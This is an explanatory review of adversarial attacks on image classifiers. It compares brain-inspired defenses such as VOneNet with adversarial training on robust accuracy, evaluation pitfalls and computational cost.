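# Brain-inspired defenses and adversarial training compared on robustness and cost

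## What is compared: perturbation budgets, attacks and costs

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one of a fixed set of categories. Most classifiers today are neural networks, and an attacker can make them mislabel a photograph by changing its pixels very slightly in a direction computed from the network itself. The network may then label a cat as a sleeping bag, for example, although a person sees no difference between the two pictures. The altered picture is called an adversarial example, and the alteration is called an adversarial perturbation.

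Two lines of work aim to remove the weakness. Adversarial training attacks the network during training and fits it to the worst pictures the attack can find instead of the clean ones. Brain-inspired defenses copy some feature of human and monkey vision, which does not break down in this way.

Brain-inspired defenses fall into a few families. Simulated-cortex defenses put a fixed model of early vision in front of an ordinary network. Dapello, Marques and colleagues (2020) modeled the primary visual cortex in *Simulating a Primary Visual Cortex at the Front of CNNs Improves Robustness*, and Piper, Oliveira and Marques (2025) added the retina and the relay station between eye and cortex in *Explicitly Modeling Subcortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness*. Retinal blur and sampling defenses degrade the picture away from a point of gaze. Shah and Raj (2023) blurred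 the periphery and reduced its color in *Training on Foveated Images Improves Robustness to Adversarial Attacks*. Sparse coding defenses represent a picture with a small number of active units, as in *Improved Robustness from Biologically Inspired Sparse Contrast Representations* (2025). Other defenses train a network so that its internal activity resembles recordings from animal or human brains. *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages* (2026) examines networks of this kind.

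### Perturbation budgets

A network receives a color picture as a list of numbers between 0 and 1, one for each pixel in each of three color channels. Most of the comparisons use ImageNet, which has more than a million photographs in 1,000 categories. After the usual cropping to 224 × 224 pixels, each picture has 150,528 numbers. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) defines an adversarial example as an input that is close to the original under some measure of distance and that the classifier gets wrong. The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest distance the attacker may use.

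Researchers measure that distance with one of three norms. The L∞ norm is the largest change to any single number in the list. The L2 norm is the Euclidean length of the whole change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The L1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes. An L∞ budget lets the attacker change every number by a small amount. An L1 budget of 40, the smallest that Dapello and colleagues used, would let an attacker move 40 of the 150,528 numbers from one end of the range to the other, or change every number by about 0.07 of a brightness level.

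The meaning of an L2 budget also depends on image size. The customary L2 budget on CIFAR-10, a set of 32 × 32 images in ten categories, is 0.5. Spread evenly, this changes each number in a CIFAR-10 image by 2.3 brightness levels, but each number in an ImageNet image by only a third of a level. The meaning of an L∞ budget does not depend on image size, so the table gives all L∞ budgets on one scale, the 256 brightness levels of an ordinary 8-bit image. Ecoset, one of the datasets in the table, is a collection of 1.4 million photographs in 565 everyday categories.

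| L∞ budget | Brightness levels | Where it is customary |
|---|---|---|
| 1/1020 | 0.25 | ImageNet; weakest attack on simulated-cortex networks |
| 0.002 | 0.51 | ImageNet and Ecoset; tests of retinal defenses |
| 1/255 | 1 | ImageNet; tests of simulated-cortex networks |
| 0.008 | 2.04 | CIFAR-10, Ecoset and ImageNet; training budget of Shah and Raj's adversarially trained baseline |
| 4/255 | 4 | ImageNet; standard budget for adversarial training and leaderboards |
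| 8/255 | 8 | CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100; standard leaderboard budget |
| 16/255 | 16 | ImageNet; strongest L∞ attack in Piper and colleagues' tests |

The smallest budget, 1/1020, is a quarter of one brightness level. An 8-bit image file cannot store such a small change, and a monitor with 256 levels per channel cannot display it, so the perturbation exists only in the decimal numbers that enter the network. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) point out in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* that most work on adversarial examples assumes, often without saying so, that the attacker can change those numbers directly. A test at this budget is therefore much better at measuring how sharply a network's output changes near a given image than at measuring how well the network resists doctored image files.

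The budgets of 4/255 and 8/255 are conventions. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), the paper behind the main public leaderboard, adopted them from earlier work, where they were chosen so that a perturbed image should keep its true label.

### Robust accuracy and the white-box setting

Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test pictures that a network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy at a given budget is the share it classifies correctly under every change the budget permits. Nobody can compute robust accuracy exactly for a network of useful size; Croce and colleagues note that the problem is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer. Testers instead run an attack and measure the share of pictures the network still classifies correctly. A better attack might cause more errors, so this share is an upper bound on robust accuracy, and a weak attack overstates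 it.

The comparisons mostly use white-box attacks, in which the attacker knows the architecture, the weights and the defense, and can compute gradients through the whole defended network. Carlini and colleagues justify this with Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, which holds that a system should stay secure even when its design is public. If a network adds new random noise each time it runs, the attacker knows the distribution of the noise but not the next sample.

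### Projected gradient descent

The standard white-box attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the basis of both testing and training. For an L∞ budget the update is

x(t+1) = Π[ x(t) + α · sign(∇L(x(t), y)) ]

where x(t) is the picture after t steps, y its correct label, L the network's loss (a number that grows as the network gives the correct label less probability), α the step size and Π the projection. In practice:

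1. The attack starts from the original picture or from a random point inside the budget.
2. It runs the network and computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the picture. For each number in the list, the sign of the gradient gives the direction that raises the loss.
3. It moves every number by α in that direction.
4. It projects: any number now more than ε from its original value goes back to the limit, and anything below 0 or above 1 goes back into range.
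5. It repeats from step 2.

Under a budget ε of 4/255, or about 0.016, a number that starts at 0.500 must stay between 0.484 and 0.516. Piper and colleagues take 64 steps of ε/32 each, so a number can move 2ε in total, enough to cross from one edge of its allowed range to the other. For L2 and L1 budgets, the attack rescales the gradient to a fixed length instead of taking its sign.

The fast gradient sign method, an older and much weaker attack, takes a single step of size ε. Carlini and colleagues warn against relying on it because many ineffective defenses stop it.

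Mądry and colleagues tested the many-step version, PGD, by restarting it from 100,000 random points around individual test pictures. The final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers, so they conjectured that no attack using only gradients would do much better. This was somewhat optimistic. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced failures of PGD to its fixed step size and to the cross-entropy loss. When a network is extremely confident, the gradient of that loss rounds to zero and gives PGD no direction in which to change the picture. Multiplying a network's output scores by a large constant can therefore make it look far more robust without changing any of its decisions.

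AutoAttack runs four attacks and counts an image as misclassified if any of them succeeds. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, one using the usual loss and the other a loss that does not change when the model's outputs are rescaled. The third searches for the smallest perturbation that changes the label. The fourth, Square Attack, uses random search and no gradients. In tests on 49 published deterministic models, AutoAttack gave lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported for all but one. The gap was more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight.

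### Two checks for noisy networks

Several brain-inspired defenses add random noise inside the network, because real neurons respond differently each time they receive the same image. This makes the defenses harder to test with PGD, because the gradient from one run reflects that run's noise as well as the image, so following it may not steadily increase the loss.

The usual way to attack a randomized model is to average gradients, a method called expectation over transformation (EOT). At each step the attacker runs the network k times on the same picture, averages the k gradients and moves along the average. This works because the gradient of the average loss equals the average of the gradients. With independent noise, the error in the estimated gradient is proportional to 1/√k, while the computation grows in proportion to k. Dapello and colleagues average 10 gradients at each of 64 steps,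 which makes 640 gradient computations per picture at every perturbation budget. Croce and Hein average 20. When they attacked three randomized models this way with AutoAttack, robust accuracy was 5.9, 22.6 and 26.5 points below the published figures.

The other check is for gradient masking, where a network looks robust only because the attack receives useless gradients. The perturbations that fool it still exist. Athalye and colleagues found that seven of nine defenses accepted at one leading conference in 2018 relied on an effect of this kind, and they broke six of the seven completely. They also listed five warning signs:

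- one-step attacks beat many-step attacks;
- attacks without access to gradients beat attacks that have it;
- an attack with no limit on its budget still fails on some pictures;
- random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss;
- a larger budget does not raise the attack's success.

A defense that shows any of these five signs is suspect, but one that shows none can still be less robust than it appears. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) tested a method that adds noise of trainable strength to a network's weights and shows none of the signs. On adversarially trained networks, with 100 ImageNet categories and a budget of 4/255, the noise raised robust accuracy under ordinary PGD from 50.9% to 60.6%. When the attack averaged 25 gradients, the noisy network's accuracy fell to 44.5%, below that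 of the network without noise. For a noisy defense, passing the checklist is therefore weak evidence of robustness unless the defense is also tested with gradient averaging.

Gradient-free attacks are a weak substitute for gradient-based ones on randomized models, which Carlini and colleagues observe are the most common kind of model on which gradient-free attacks fail. Croce and colleagues exclude randomized models from RobustBench, partly because a network whose output varies between runs needs a different definition of robust accuracy. Noisy brain-inspired networks are therefore excluded from the standard leaderboard, and the evidence about them comes from individual papers that use their own attacks.

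### Common corruptions

Photographs can also be corrupted without an attacker. The usual test for this is ImageNet-C, which applies 15 types of corruption to the ImageNet validation images at five levels of severity. The types fall into four groups: noise, blur, weather (snow, frost, fog, brightness) and digital effects such as JPEG compression and low contrast. The score is the average accuracy over all 75 combinations of type and severity.

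Corruptions have no budget in the sense used above. Many change the picture by far more than 16/255, and people can easily see them. They also don't depend on the network being tested, so ImageNet-C measures average-case robustness, while an attack searches for the worst case. Results on the two can differ widely. Carlini and colleagues give the example of a system that fails once in a billion random trials. A million trials would have less than a 0.1% chance of exposing the fault, but an attacker who searches for it may find it directly.

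### Three kinds of cost

Making a model more robust usually lowers its accuracy on ordinary pictures, called clean accuracy. Whether that loss is worthwhile depends on how often attacks happen. A defense that loses 10 points of clean accuracy and gains 40 points under attack raises overall accuracy only when more than one picture in five is adversarial (10 divided by 50). It can be worthwhile at a lower rate of attack if errors under attack do more harm than ordinary errors.

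Training also takes compute, but only once. Adversarial training with a ten-step attack needs ten extra gradient computations for each weight update. A fixed front end needs no attack during training, which Dapello and colleagues count as one of its main advantages.

Inference compute is the computation a trained network uses each time it classifies a picture. An adversarially trained network runs as fast as an ordinary one of the same design. Shah and Raj's retinal model needs extra inference compute because it uses five gaze points per picture and a second network to choose them. A method can do well on one of these measures and badly on another, and many papers report only the first.

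### Why an average can reverse a ranking

Papers often condense robustness into one number by averaging accuracy over several budgets. The choice of budgets can then settle which method wins. Here are two invented networks, A with high clean accuracy and a steep decline, B with lower clean accuracy and a gentle one:

| L∞ budget | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| none (clean) | 72% | 62% |
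| 1/1020 | 68% | 61% |
| 1/255 | 54% | 57% |
| 4/255 | 5% | 35% |
| 16/255 | 0% | 3% |

The curves cross between 1/1020 and 1/255. A averages 61% over those two budgets and B averages 59%. Over all four budgets, B's average is higher (39% versus about 32%), almost entirely because of its 30-point lead at 4/255. The 16/255 budget barely affects the comparison because both networks perform very poorly there.

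Real comparisons also differ in the budgets they average over. For L∞ attacks, Dapello and colleagues' main results average over budgets of 1/1020 and 1/255, while Piper and colleagues add 4/255 and 16/255. Both also include accuracy on corruptions in their overall scores. The strength of the attack can also change which model wins. If A is a noisy network and gradient averaging lowers its accuracy by five points at each of the two smallest budgets, its average over those budgets drops to 56%, and B wins there as well.

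## Adversarial training: how it works, what it achieves and what it costs

Papers on brain-inspired defenses usually compare their network with an adversarially trained one. Adversarial training has improved a great deal since 2019, so the choice of adversarially trained network can determine which defense looks better as easily as the choice of budgets can.

### The min-max objective

Ordinary training looks for the weights θ that give the lowest average loss on the training pictures. Adversarial training looks for the weights that give the lowest average of the worst loss an attacker could cause:

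min over θ of E(x, y) [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

Here x is a training picture, y its label, δ the perturbation, f_θ the network with weights θ, L the loss, and E the average over the training data. The inner maximum is an attack, which trainers approximate with PGD, and the outer minimum is training. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, use the customary CIFAR-10 settings: a budget of 8/255 and ten attack steps of 2/255 each. One weight update then goes as follows:

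1. Draw a batch of training pictures and add a random perturbation within the budget to each.
2. Hold the weights fixed and run ten PGD steps, so that each picture moves toward higher loss.
3. Run the network on the attacked pictures and compute the loss against the original labels.
4. Compute the gradient of that loss with respect to the weights, and change the weights to lower it.

The next batch needs a new attack, because the weights have changed and the old perturbations no longer fit them.

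Step 4 treats the perturbation as a constant, although it depends on the weights. Mądry and colleagues justified this with Danskin's theorem, by which the gradient of the maximum loss equals the gradient of the loss at the perturbation that maximizes it. The result is exact only if the attack finds that perturbation. A weak attack therefore gives the wrong gradient, and the network may learn to resist that attack and little else.

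Many recent recipes use a different loss, called TRADES, in step 3. It adds the ordinary loss on the clean picture to a penalty for any difference between the network's outputs on the clean and attacked versions. A coefficient on the penalty sets how much clean accuracy the trainer gives up for robustness.

Adversarial training also overfits. According to *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), robust accuracy on test pictures usually jumps when the trainer first lowers the learning rate, then falls for the rest of training. Trainers can counter this by stopping early or adding more training pictures. The strongest CIFAR-10 models use a very large number of extra pictures.

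### Counting the passes

A forward pass runs a picture through the network, and a backward pass computes gradients. An attack with K steps adds K forward and K backward passes to each weight update. The attack's backward passes take less computation than the one that updates the weights, since they need only the gradient with respect to the picture. Bartoldson and colleagues count each of the attack's backward passes as about one forward pass of computation and the weight-updating backward pass as about two. By this count, an ordinary update requires the computation of 3 forward passes, and an update with a K-step attack requires that of 2K + 3.

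| Training method | Cost per update, in forward passes | Relative to ordinary training |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3 | 1× |
| One-step attack | 5 | 1.7× |
| Three-step attack | 9 | 3× |
| Ten-step attack | 23 | 7.7× |
| Ten-step attack with TRADES | 27 | 9× |

The last row is Bartoldson and colleagues' own figure, which they confirmed by counting the operations in their training code. TRADES takes more computation because it also runs the network on the clean pictures and its final backward pass covers two versions of every picture.

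The table gives the computation needed for one update. Robust networks also benefit from more parameters and more training images than ordinary networks do, so the total computation can grow by much more than nine times.

### Free and fast variants

The backward pass that updates the weights can also provide the gradient for the picture with almost no extra computation. Free adversarial training uses this by showing the network the same batch several times in a row and updating both the weights and the perturbation with a single backward pass each time. If the trainer repeats every batch eight times, it makes an eighth as many passes through the dataset, so the total computation is close to that of ordinary training. However, each perturbation was computed for slightly older weights, and the network sees fewer distinct batches. On RobustBench, a free-trained CIFAR-10 network has 41.47% robust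 accuracy at 8/255, against 44.04% for Mądry and colleagues' many-step network of the same architecture.

Fast adversarial training still generates a new attack for every batch, but uses only one large step from a random starting point. Its main risk is catastrophic overfitting, in which the network becomes robust to this one-step attack partway through training while its accuracy against many-step PGD drops to nearly zero. A trainer who monitors only the one-step attack will not notice the drop.

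Even when training doesn't collapse, the resulting network can be vulnerable to some attacks. Stalder, Grewe and colleagues (2026), in *A combination of noise and bilateral filters achieve supralinear and scalable adversarial robustness in CNNs*, found that a fast-trained CIFAR-10 network did well against most of their attacks but kept only 20.9% accuracy against the Carlini–Wagner attack, which optimizes a different loss. On ImageNet, the toolkit paper *EasyRobust* (2025) reports a ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer network, with accuracy under AutoAttack 6.32 points higher than a free-trained one and 8.66 points higher than a fast-trained one. Its clean accuracy is also higher, by 5.14 and 9.48 points respectively. Some of these gains may come from other improvements to the training method, so they are an upper estimate of how much accuracy the shortcuts lose.

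Using weaker attacks for most of adversarial training saves computation and seems to lose very little robustness, as long as the final stage uses stronger ones. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2024) train for a long stage on small pictures (112 × 112 pixels) with one-step attacks, then for a short stage on full-size pictures with three-step attacks. In their tests on a mid-sized network, using three steps in the long stage as well doubled that stage's computation and left robust accuracy at 52.5%. Using one step in the short stage lowered it to 50.6%.

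### Synthetic pictures and the 2024 scaling study

CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training pictures, and since about 2021 the best results on it have come from adding pictures made by generative models. Bartoldson and colleagues asked how far this could go. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million synthetic pictures, using generators of varying quality. They then fitted formulas for the test loss, of which the simplest is

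L(N, D) = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

where N is the number of parameters, D the number of training pictures, and A, B, α and β fitted constants. E is the loss that would remain with an unlimited network and unlimited data. In the full version, B and E also depend on how closely the synthetic pictures resemble real ones.

The fit implies that, with good synthetic data, the network and the dataset should grow at about the same rate. Earlier record holders had not done this. The previous best network, with 267 million parameters, was too large for its computing budget. A network of 79 million parameters, trained on more pictures with the same computation, reached 71.59% under AutoAttack, about a point higher than the previous best.

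Their largest run used a WideResNet-94-16, a convolutional network 94 layers deep and 16 times the standard width. It has roughly 365 million parameters, estimated from the sizes of shallower WideResNets. Training used 500 million examples, drawn from 300 million different synthetic images mixed with the real ones, and took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. The network reached 93.68% clean accuracy and 73.71% under AutoAttack at 8/255.

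The same formulas predict that robust accuracy will level off near 90% however much computation is used. To see why, three members of the team classified the 2,629 attacked test pictures that had fooled the best network. Assuming people would classify all the other attacked pictures correctly, average human accuracy is 90.46%, close to the predicted ceiling. The team judged 727 of the pictures invalid because the attack had blurred the object beyond recognition or turned it into something else. Without those pictures, the network's robust accuracy is 79.49%.

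Three raters from the research team are a weak basis for a human benchmark. Still, the study casts some doubt on the assumption behind the 8/255 budget, that a perturbed picture keeps its true label. When the attacked network is this robust, about 7% of the test pictures apparently do not. Reaching the ceiling by scale alone is also infeasible with present methods. The authors estimate that it would take 10³⁰ operations, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest GPUs of the time.

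### The strongest models

The public record has changed slowly since then. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) analyzed all 186 adversarially trained models on the main leaderboards in July 2026 and found none newer than 2024. Stalder and colleagues, who cut training computation by adding noise and filters to the input, still compare their results with WideResNet-94-16.

| Dataset and L∞ budget | Model | Parameters | Extra training data | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy |
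|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | WideResNet-94-16 | about 365 million | 300 million synthetic pictures | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | WideResNet-94-16 with MeanSparse | about 365 million | same | 93.60% | 75.28% (73.10% under a tailored attack) |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Swin-L | 197 million | none | 78.9% | 59.6% |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | Swin-L with MeanSparse | about 197 million | none | 78.80% | 62.12% |
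| ImageNet, 4/255 | ViT-g/14 | 1.01 billion | about 1.3 billion captioned web pictures | 83.9% | 71.0% |

MeanSparse is an operation added to an already trained network that removes small deviations of internal features from their average. Its CIFAR-10 entry appeared to set a record until an attack that used a smooth approximation of the operation to compute gradients lowered its robust accuracy. RobustBench now lists it at 73.10%, just below the unmodified network. A second MeanSparse model on the list lost 3.1 points in the same way. The ImageNet leader among the models Bunzel analyzed is a Swin-L with MeanSparse. Its robust accuracy of 62.12% was measured with AutoAttack alone, so the true value may well be a few points lower.

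Swin-L and ViT-g/14 are vision transformers, networks that cut a picture into patches and learn which patches to relate to one another. Wang and colleagues trained ViT-g/14, which is the strongest model on ImageNet in the table and does not appear in Bunzel's list. They matched each picture to its caption, using a text encoder from an existing image-and-text model, so they could train on web pictures without category labels.

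Small test samples make these rankings less certain. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) lists the adversarially trained Swin-L at 62.3% under AutoAttack on 1,000 random ImageNet pictures, whereas Wang and colleagues report 59.6% on the leaderboard's 5,000. With 1,000 pictures, the sampling error is about three points either way. Reznik and colleagues also find that accuracy is lower under AutoAttack than under a 100-step PGD attack, by 1.6 points for the two largest networks and by 4.3 points for a ResNet-101. Robust accuracies measured with PGD, as in most brain-inspired papers, are probably too high by a similar amount for adversarially trained networks of ordinary size.

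### The ResNet-50 checkpoint behind many comparisons

Several brain-inspired papers take their adversarially trained baseline from a software library called "robustness", which Mądry's group at MIT released in 2019. The library includes a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet at a budget of 4/255, and a second one trained at 8/255. Its documentation gives their accuracy under the library's own PGD attack, rounded here to whole percentages:

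| Test budget (L∞) | Trained at 4/255 | Trained at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|
| none (clean) | 62% | 48% |
| 4/255 | 34% | 33% |
| 8/255 | 13% | 20% |
| 16/255 | 2% | 5% |

AutoAttack lowers the 2019 checkpoint's robust accuracy from 34% to about 29%. ViT-g/14 is 42 points better at that budget and 21 points better on clean pictures, but it has about 40 times as many parameters, and few laboratories could train it. The ResNet-101 that Reznik and colleagues tested is a closer match. It is a deeper network of the same family, with 44.5 million parameters against about 26 million. Its accuracy is 71.0% on clean pictures and 42.2% under AutoAttack, about 9 and 13 points higher than the 2019 checkpoint's, without extra data or a new kind of architecture. Beating the 2019 checkpoint therefore doesn't show that a brain-inspired network beats adversarial training as people now practice it. This affects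 the clean-accuracy comparison most, since a network nine points better than the 2019 checkpoint would have no advantage over the ResNet-101.

### Beyond the training budget

The objective constrains the loss only within the training budget, and robustness falls quickly beyond it. The checkpoint trained at 4/255 loses more than half its robust accuracy when the test budget doubles and nearly all of it when the budget quadruples.

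Training at a larger budget helps less than one might expect. Compared with the network trained at the smaller budget, the network trained at 8/255 is 7 points more accurate at 8/255 and 3 points more accurate at 16/255, but it is no better at 4/255 and 14 points less accurate on clean pictures. Its average accuracy over those three attack budgets is higher (19% against 16%), but its average is lower when clean accuracy is included as a fourth term (26.5% against about 28%).

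Addepalli, Jain and colleagues explain part of the loss of clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 in *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*. With a perturbation bound of 16/255, some perturbations make a frog look like a deer even to a person. Standard adversarial training still uses the label "frog" for these images, so the network has to learn labels that contradict what the pictures show.

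Their remedy is to treat two kinds of attacked picture differently. Up to 12/255 they train more or less in the usual way. Above that, they alternate between two attacks:

- One attack raises the loss while keeping the picture perceptually close to the original, as judged by a distance between network features that tracks human similarity ratings. The network must keep its original answer on these pictures.
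- The other attack only raises the loss, so the object may really change. Here the target is a mixture of the network's answers on the clean picture and on one attacked at a still larger budget, which lets the network change its mind in part.

They compared the result with a strong earlier method called adversarial weight perturbation, which also perturbs the weights during training. Both methods used a WideResNet-34-10 and no extra data.

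| CIFAR-10 test | Adversarial weight perturbation | Addepalli and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 85.36% | 85.32% |
| L∞ 8/255, AutoAttack | 56.17% | 58.04% |
| L∞ 16/255, gradient-free attacks | 30.87% | 35.31% |
| L2 budget of 1, AutoAttack | 28.86% | 34.54% |
| Common corruptions | 75.83% | 76.78% |

So training up to 16/255 need not reduce clean accuracy, and the two methods took about the same time to train. But 35.31% is not a worst-case figure, because Addepalli and colleagues used only gradient-free attacks at 16/255. They reasoned that gradient attacks on a robust network tend to change what the picture shows. That is sensible, but it means the figure can't be compared directly with another paper's white-box result at 16/255. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories, the method reaches only 17.15% at that budget.

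### Other norms and ordinary corruptions

Training against L∞ attacks never shows a network the large changes to a few numbers that L1 and L2 budgets permit. In the tests that Wang and colleagues report, the L1 budget is 75, only about 3% of the total change that an L∞ budget of 4/255 permits on a picture of 224 × 224 pixels. Most L∞-trained networks still do far worse against it:

| ImageNet model, trained at L∞ 4/255 | L∞ 4/255 | L2 budget of 2 | L1 budget of 75 |
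|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B | 55.8% | 44.7% | 21.2% |
| ConvNeXt-B with convolutional stem | 56.3% | 49.4% | 23.6% |
| ConvNeXt-L with convolutional stem, larger test pictures | 59.4% | 56.2% | 33.8% |
| ViT-g/14 | 71.0% | 70.4% | 46.7% |

ConvNeXt is a modern convolutional network. In *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, Singh, Croce and Hein (2023) replaced its first layer, which cuts the picture into separate patches, with a convolutional stem made of a few small overlapping filters. They found that such changes help more against unseen norms than against the one used in training. The first two rows show the same pattern, with gains of 4.7 points for L2 and half a point for L∞, although the two networks also differ in how their training began. Scale narrows the gap further. ViT-g/14 is almost as accurate under L2 as under L∞, but its accuracy is about a third lower under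 L1.

Results on corruptions are mixed. Dapello and colleagues found that the 2019 checkpoint does worse than an ordinary ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C. *The Impact of Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, a study of black-box tests that include ImageNet-C, found that adversarial fine-tuning of ResNet-50s helped with changes to structure but not with changes to color. This is plausible, since a shift in color or brightness moves many pixel values in the same direction by much more than 4/255, and the training attack produces no images like that. Across the models in the study, making the network ten times larger lowered the rate of successful attacks by about 13.4% on average, and using ten times more data lowered it by about 3.2%.

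### The price in clean accuracy

Papers on robust models seldom report the same network's accuracy with ordinary training. Bunzel looked up that figure for nearly every leaderboard model. On ImageNet, adversarially trained networks average 8.5 points less clean accuracy than ordinary networks of the same architecture. The average loss is 7.6 points on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and 17.5 points on CIFAR-100, but Bunzel had to substitute a related architecture for many models on those two datasets. The average CIFAR-100 loss is 14 points when only exact matches are included.

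The average clean accuracy of robust ImageNet models has risen from 62.56% for those published in 2019 to 72.64% for 2022 and 77.35% for 2024. Part of this rise comes from better architectures, which also raise the accuracy of ordinarily trained models. Better training methods have a smaller effect when model size is fixed. *Generalist++* (2025), which combines ordinary and adversarial training in one procedure, raised a ResNet-50's clean accuracy from 64.02% to 65.48% and its AutoAttack accuracy by 0.92 points.

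Increasing scale has improved robustness more. Wang and colleagues started from a vision transformer with 73.0% clean accuracy and 52.5% accuracy under a 20-step PGD attack. A larger one, trained on web images with about 77 times the computation, reached 83.3% and 68.2%. More varied data helped even without longer training. When they replaced ImageNet's 1.3 million images with a collection of 13 million and kept the number of examples processed during training the same, clean accuracy rose by 1.0 point and robust accuracy by 1.4 points.

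There is some indirect evidence that the penalty itself has shrunk, although these gains do not prove it, since an ordinary network given the same data would also have improved. The best ordinary ImageNet model in Bunzel's data scores 91.0%, which is 12 points above the robust Swin-L but only 7 above ViT-g/14. Closing that much of the gap took about 12 times the training computation of the previous best robust models. Wang and colleagues estimate that using full-size pictures and strong attacks throughout, instead of their shortcuts, would have taken about 250 times as much.

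## VOneNet: a simulated primary visual cortex at small budgets

The founding ImageNet comparison between a brain-inspired defense and adversarial training used the 2019 checkpoint trained at 4/255 as its main baseline. For the defense, Dapello and colleagues built VOneResNet50, a ResNet-50 whose first layers are replaced with the VOneBlock. This block is a fixed model of the primary visual cortex (V1), the first area of the cortex to process signals from the eyes. VOneResNet50's accuracy was within about a point of the adversarially trained network's when averaged over six weak attacks, and 9 points higher on clean images.

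### The correlation behind the design

The team began with 30 existing networks, three of them adversarially trained. They measured how well each network's internal activity predicted the responses of 102 neurons in macaque V1 to 450 images. Networks that predicted the neurons better were also more accurate under weak attacks, with a correlation of 0.85. The adversarially trained networks predicted the neurons best, but the correlation was still 0.73 without them.

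This suggested building a resemblance to V1 into the network from the start. The VOneBlock accounts for about 37.5% of the explainable variance in the neurons' responses, more than any ordinarily trained network in the pool and about as much as the adversarially trained ones. However, resemblance to V1 cannot fully explain its robustness, because a version of the block without noise predicts the neurons' responses almost equally well and is far less robust. Dapello and colleagues say that the link between resemblance to V1 and robustness is far from resolved.

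### Inside the VOneBlock

The VOneBlock has three stages: filters, nonlinearities and noise. Training does not change any of them.

The filters are Gabor filters, small patches of stripes that fade out toward the edges. A Gabor filter responds strongly where the picture contains edges or stripes of matching orientation and width. Its value at position (x, y) is

G(x, y) = 1/(2πσ₁σ₂) · exp[−½(u²/σ₁² + v²/σ₂²)] · cos(2πf·u + φ)

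where u = x cos θ + y sin θ and v = −x sin θ + y cos θ. Here θ is the orientation, f the spatial frequency (stripe cycles per degree of the visual field) and φ the phase, which sets where in the patch the bright stripes fall. The patch sizes are σ₁ = n₁/f and σ₂ = n₂/f, so n₁ and n₂ give the size in stripe cycles.

The team drew 512 sets of these parameters at random, taking orientations, frequencies and sizes from distributions that physiologists had measured in monkey V1 and phases from a uniform distribution. They treated each image as 8 degrees wide, or 28 pixels per degree, so the highest permitted frequency, 5.6 cycles per degree, is one cycle every five pixels. Each filter covers 25 × 25 pixels of a single color channel, while first-layer filters in an ordinary ResNet-50 cover 7 × 7.

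Half of the 512 channels imitate simple cells and half imitate complex cells, the two main types of V1 neuron. If L(φ) is the output of a filter with phase φ, their responses are

simple cell: S = max(0, L(φ))

complex cell: C = √[L(φ)² + L(φ + 90°)²] / √2

A simple cell's response depends on exactly where a bright stripe falls. A complex cell combines two filters whose stripes are a quarter of a cycle apart, so its response changes little when an edge shifts slightly.

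The last stage adds noise. When an experimenter shows a monkey the same picture repeatedly, the number of spikes from a V1 neuron varies, with a variance about equal to the mean. The VOneBlock imitates this by turning each response R into

R + √R · z

where z is a fresh draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. Before adding the noise, the block rescales its responses to match the average spike counts of real neurons in a 25-millisecond window, which are 0.324 for a neuron responding to an image and 0.073 at rest. It then reverses the scaling. At a response of 0.324 the noise has a standard deviation of 0.57, almost twice the response itself. A single channel is therefore very unreliable on any one run, and later layers have to combine many of them.

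Real spike counts are whole numbers, but drawing whole numbers would have blocked the attacker's gradients, which is a form of gradient masking. VOneNet avoids this by drawing its noise from a normal distribution. The noise stays on during both training and use.

A trainable layer then compresses the 512 channels to 64 to match the input size of the rest of the ResNet-50. The team trained the network normally on ImageNet for 70 epochs, without any attacks.

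### The 2020 comparison

Dapello and colleagues attacked 5,000 ImageNet validation images with 64-step PGD, averaging 10 gradients at each step for the noisy networks. They used budgets of 1/1020 and 1/255 for L∞, 0.15 and 0.6 for L2, and 40 and 160 for L1. They chose the smaller budgets so that ordinary networks would differ widely in accuracy. The larger budgets are four times as big and reduce ordinary networks' accuracy almost to chance. The score under attack is the average over all six budgets.

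The comparison also included a noise-augmented ResNet-50, which was then the most accurate single method on ImageNet-C. Its developers trained it on pictures with altered textures and on pictures with added noise, continually adjusting the noise distribution to cause as many errors as possible.

| Network | Six attacks | Corruptions | Clean | Average of the three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary ResNet-50 | 16.4% | 38.8% | 75.6% | 43.6% |
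| Adversarially trained at 4/255 | 52.3% | 32.3% | 62.4% | 49.0% |
| Noise-augmented | 17.3% | 52.6% | 74.1% | 48.0% |
| VOneResNet50 | 51.1% | 40.0% | 71.7% | 54.3% |

VOneResNet50 has the best average but is not best in any single column. It loses 3.9 points of clean accuracy, while adversarial training loses 13.2. The noise-augmented network is 12.6 points better than VOneResNet50 on corrupted images and 2.4 points better on clean ones, but it has almost no resistance to attack. It is clearly the better choice for someone who expects fog and camera noise but no attackers. VOneResNet50 ranks first only if resistance to very weak attacks counts as much as accuracy on corrupted images.

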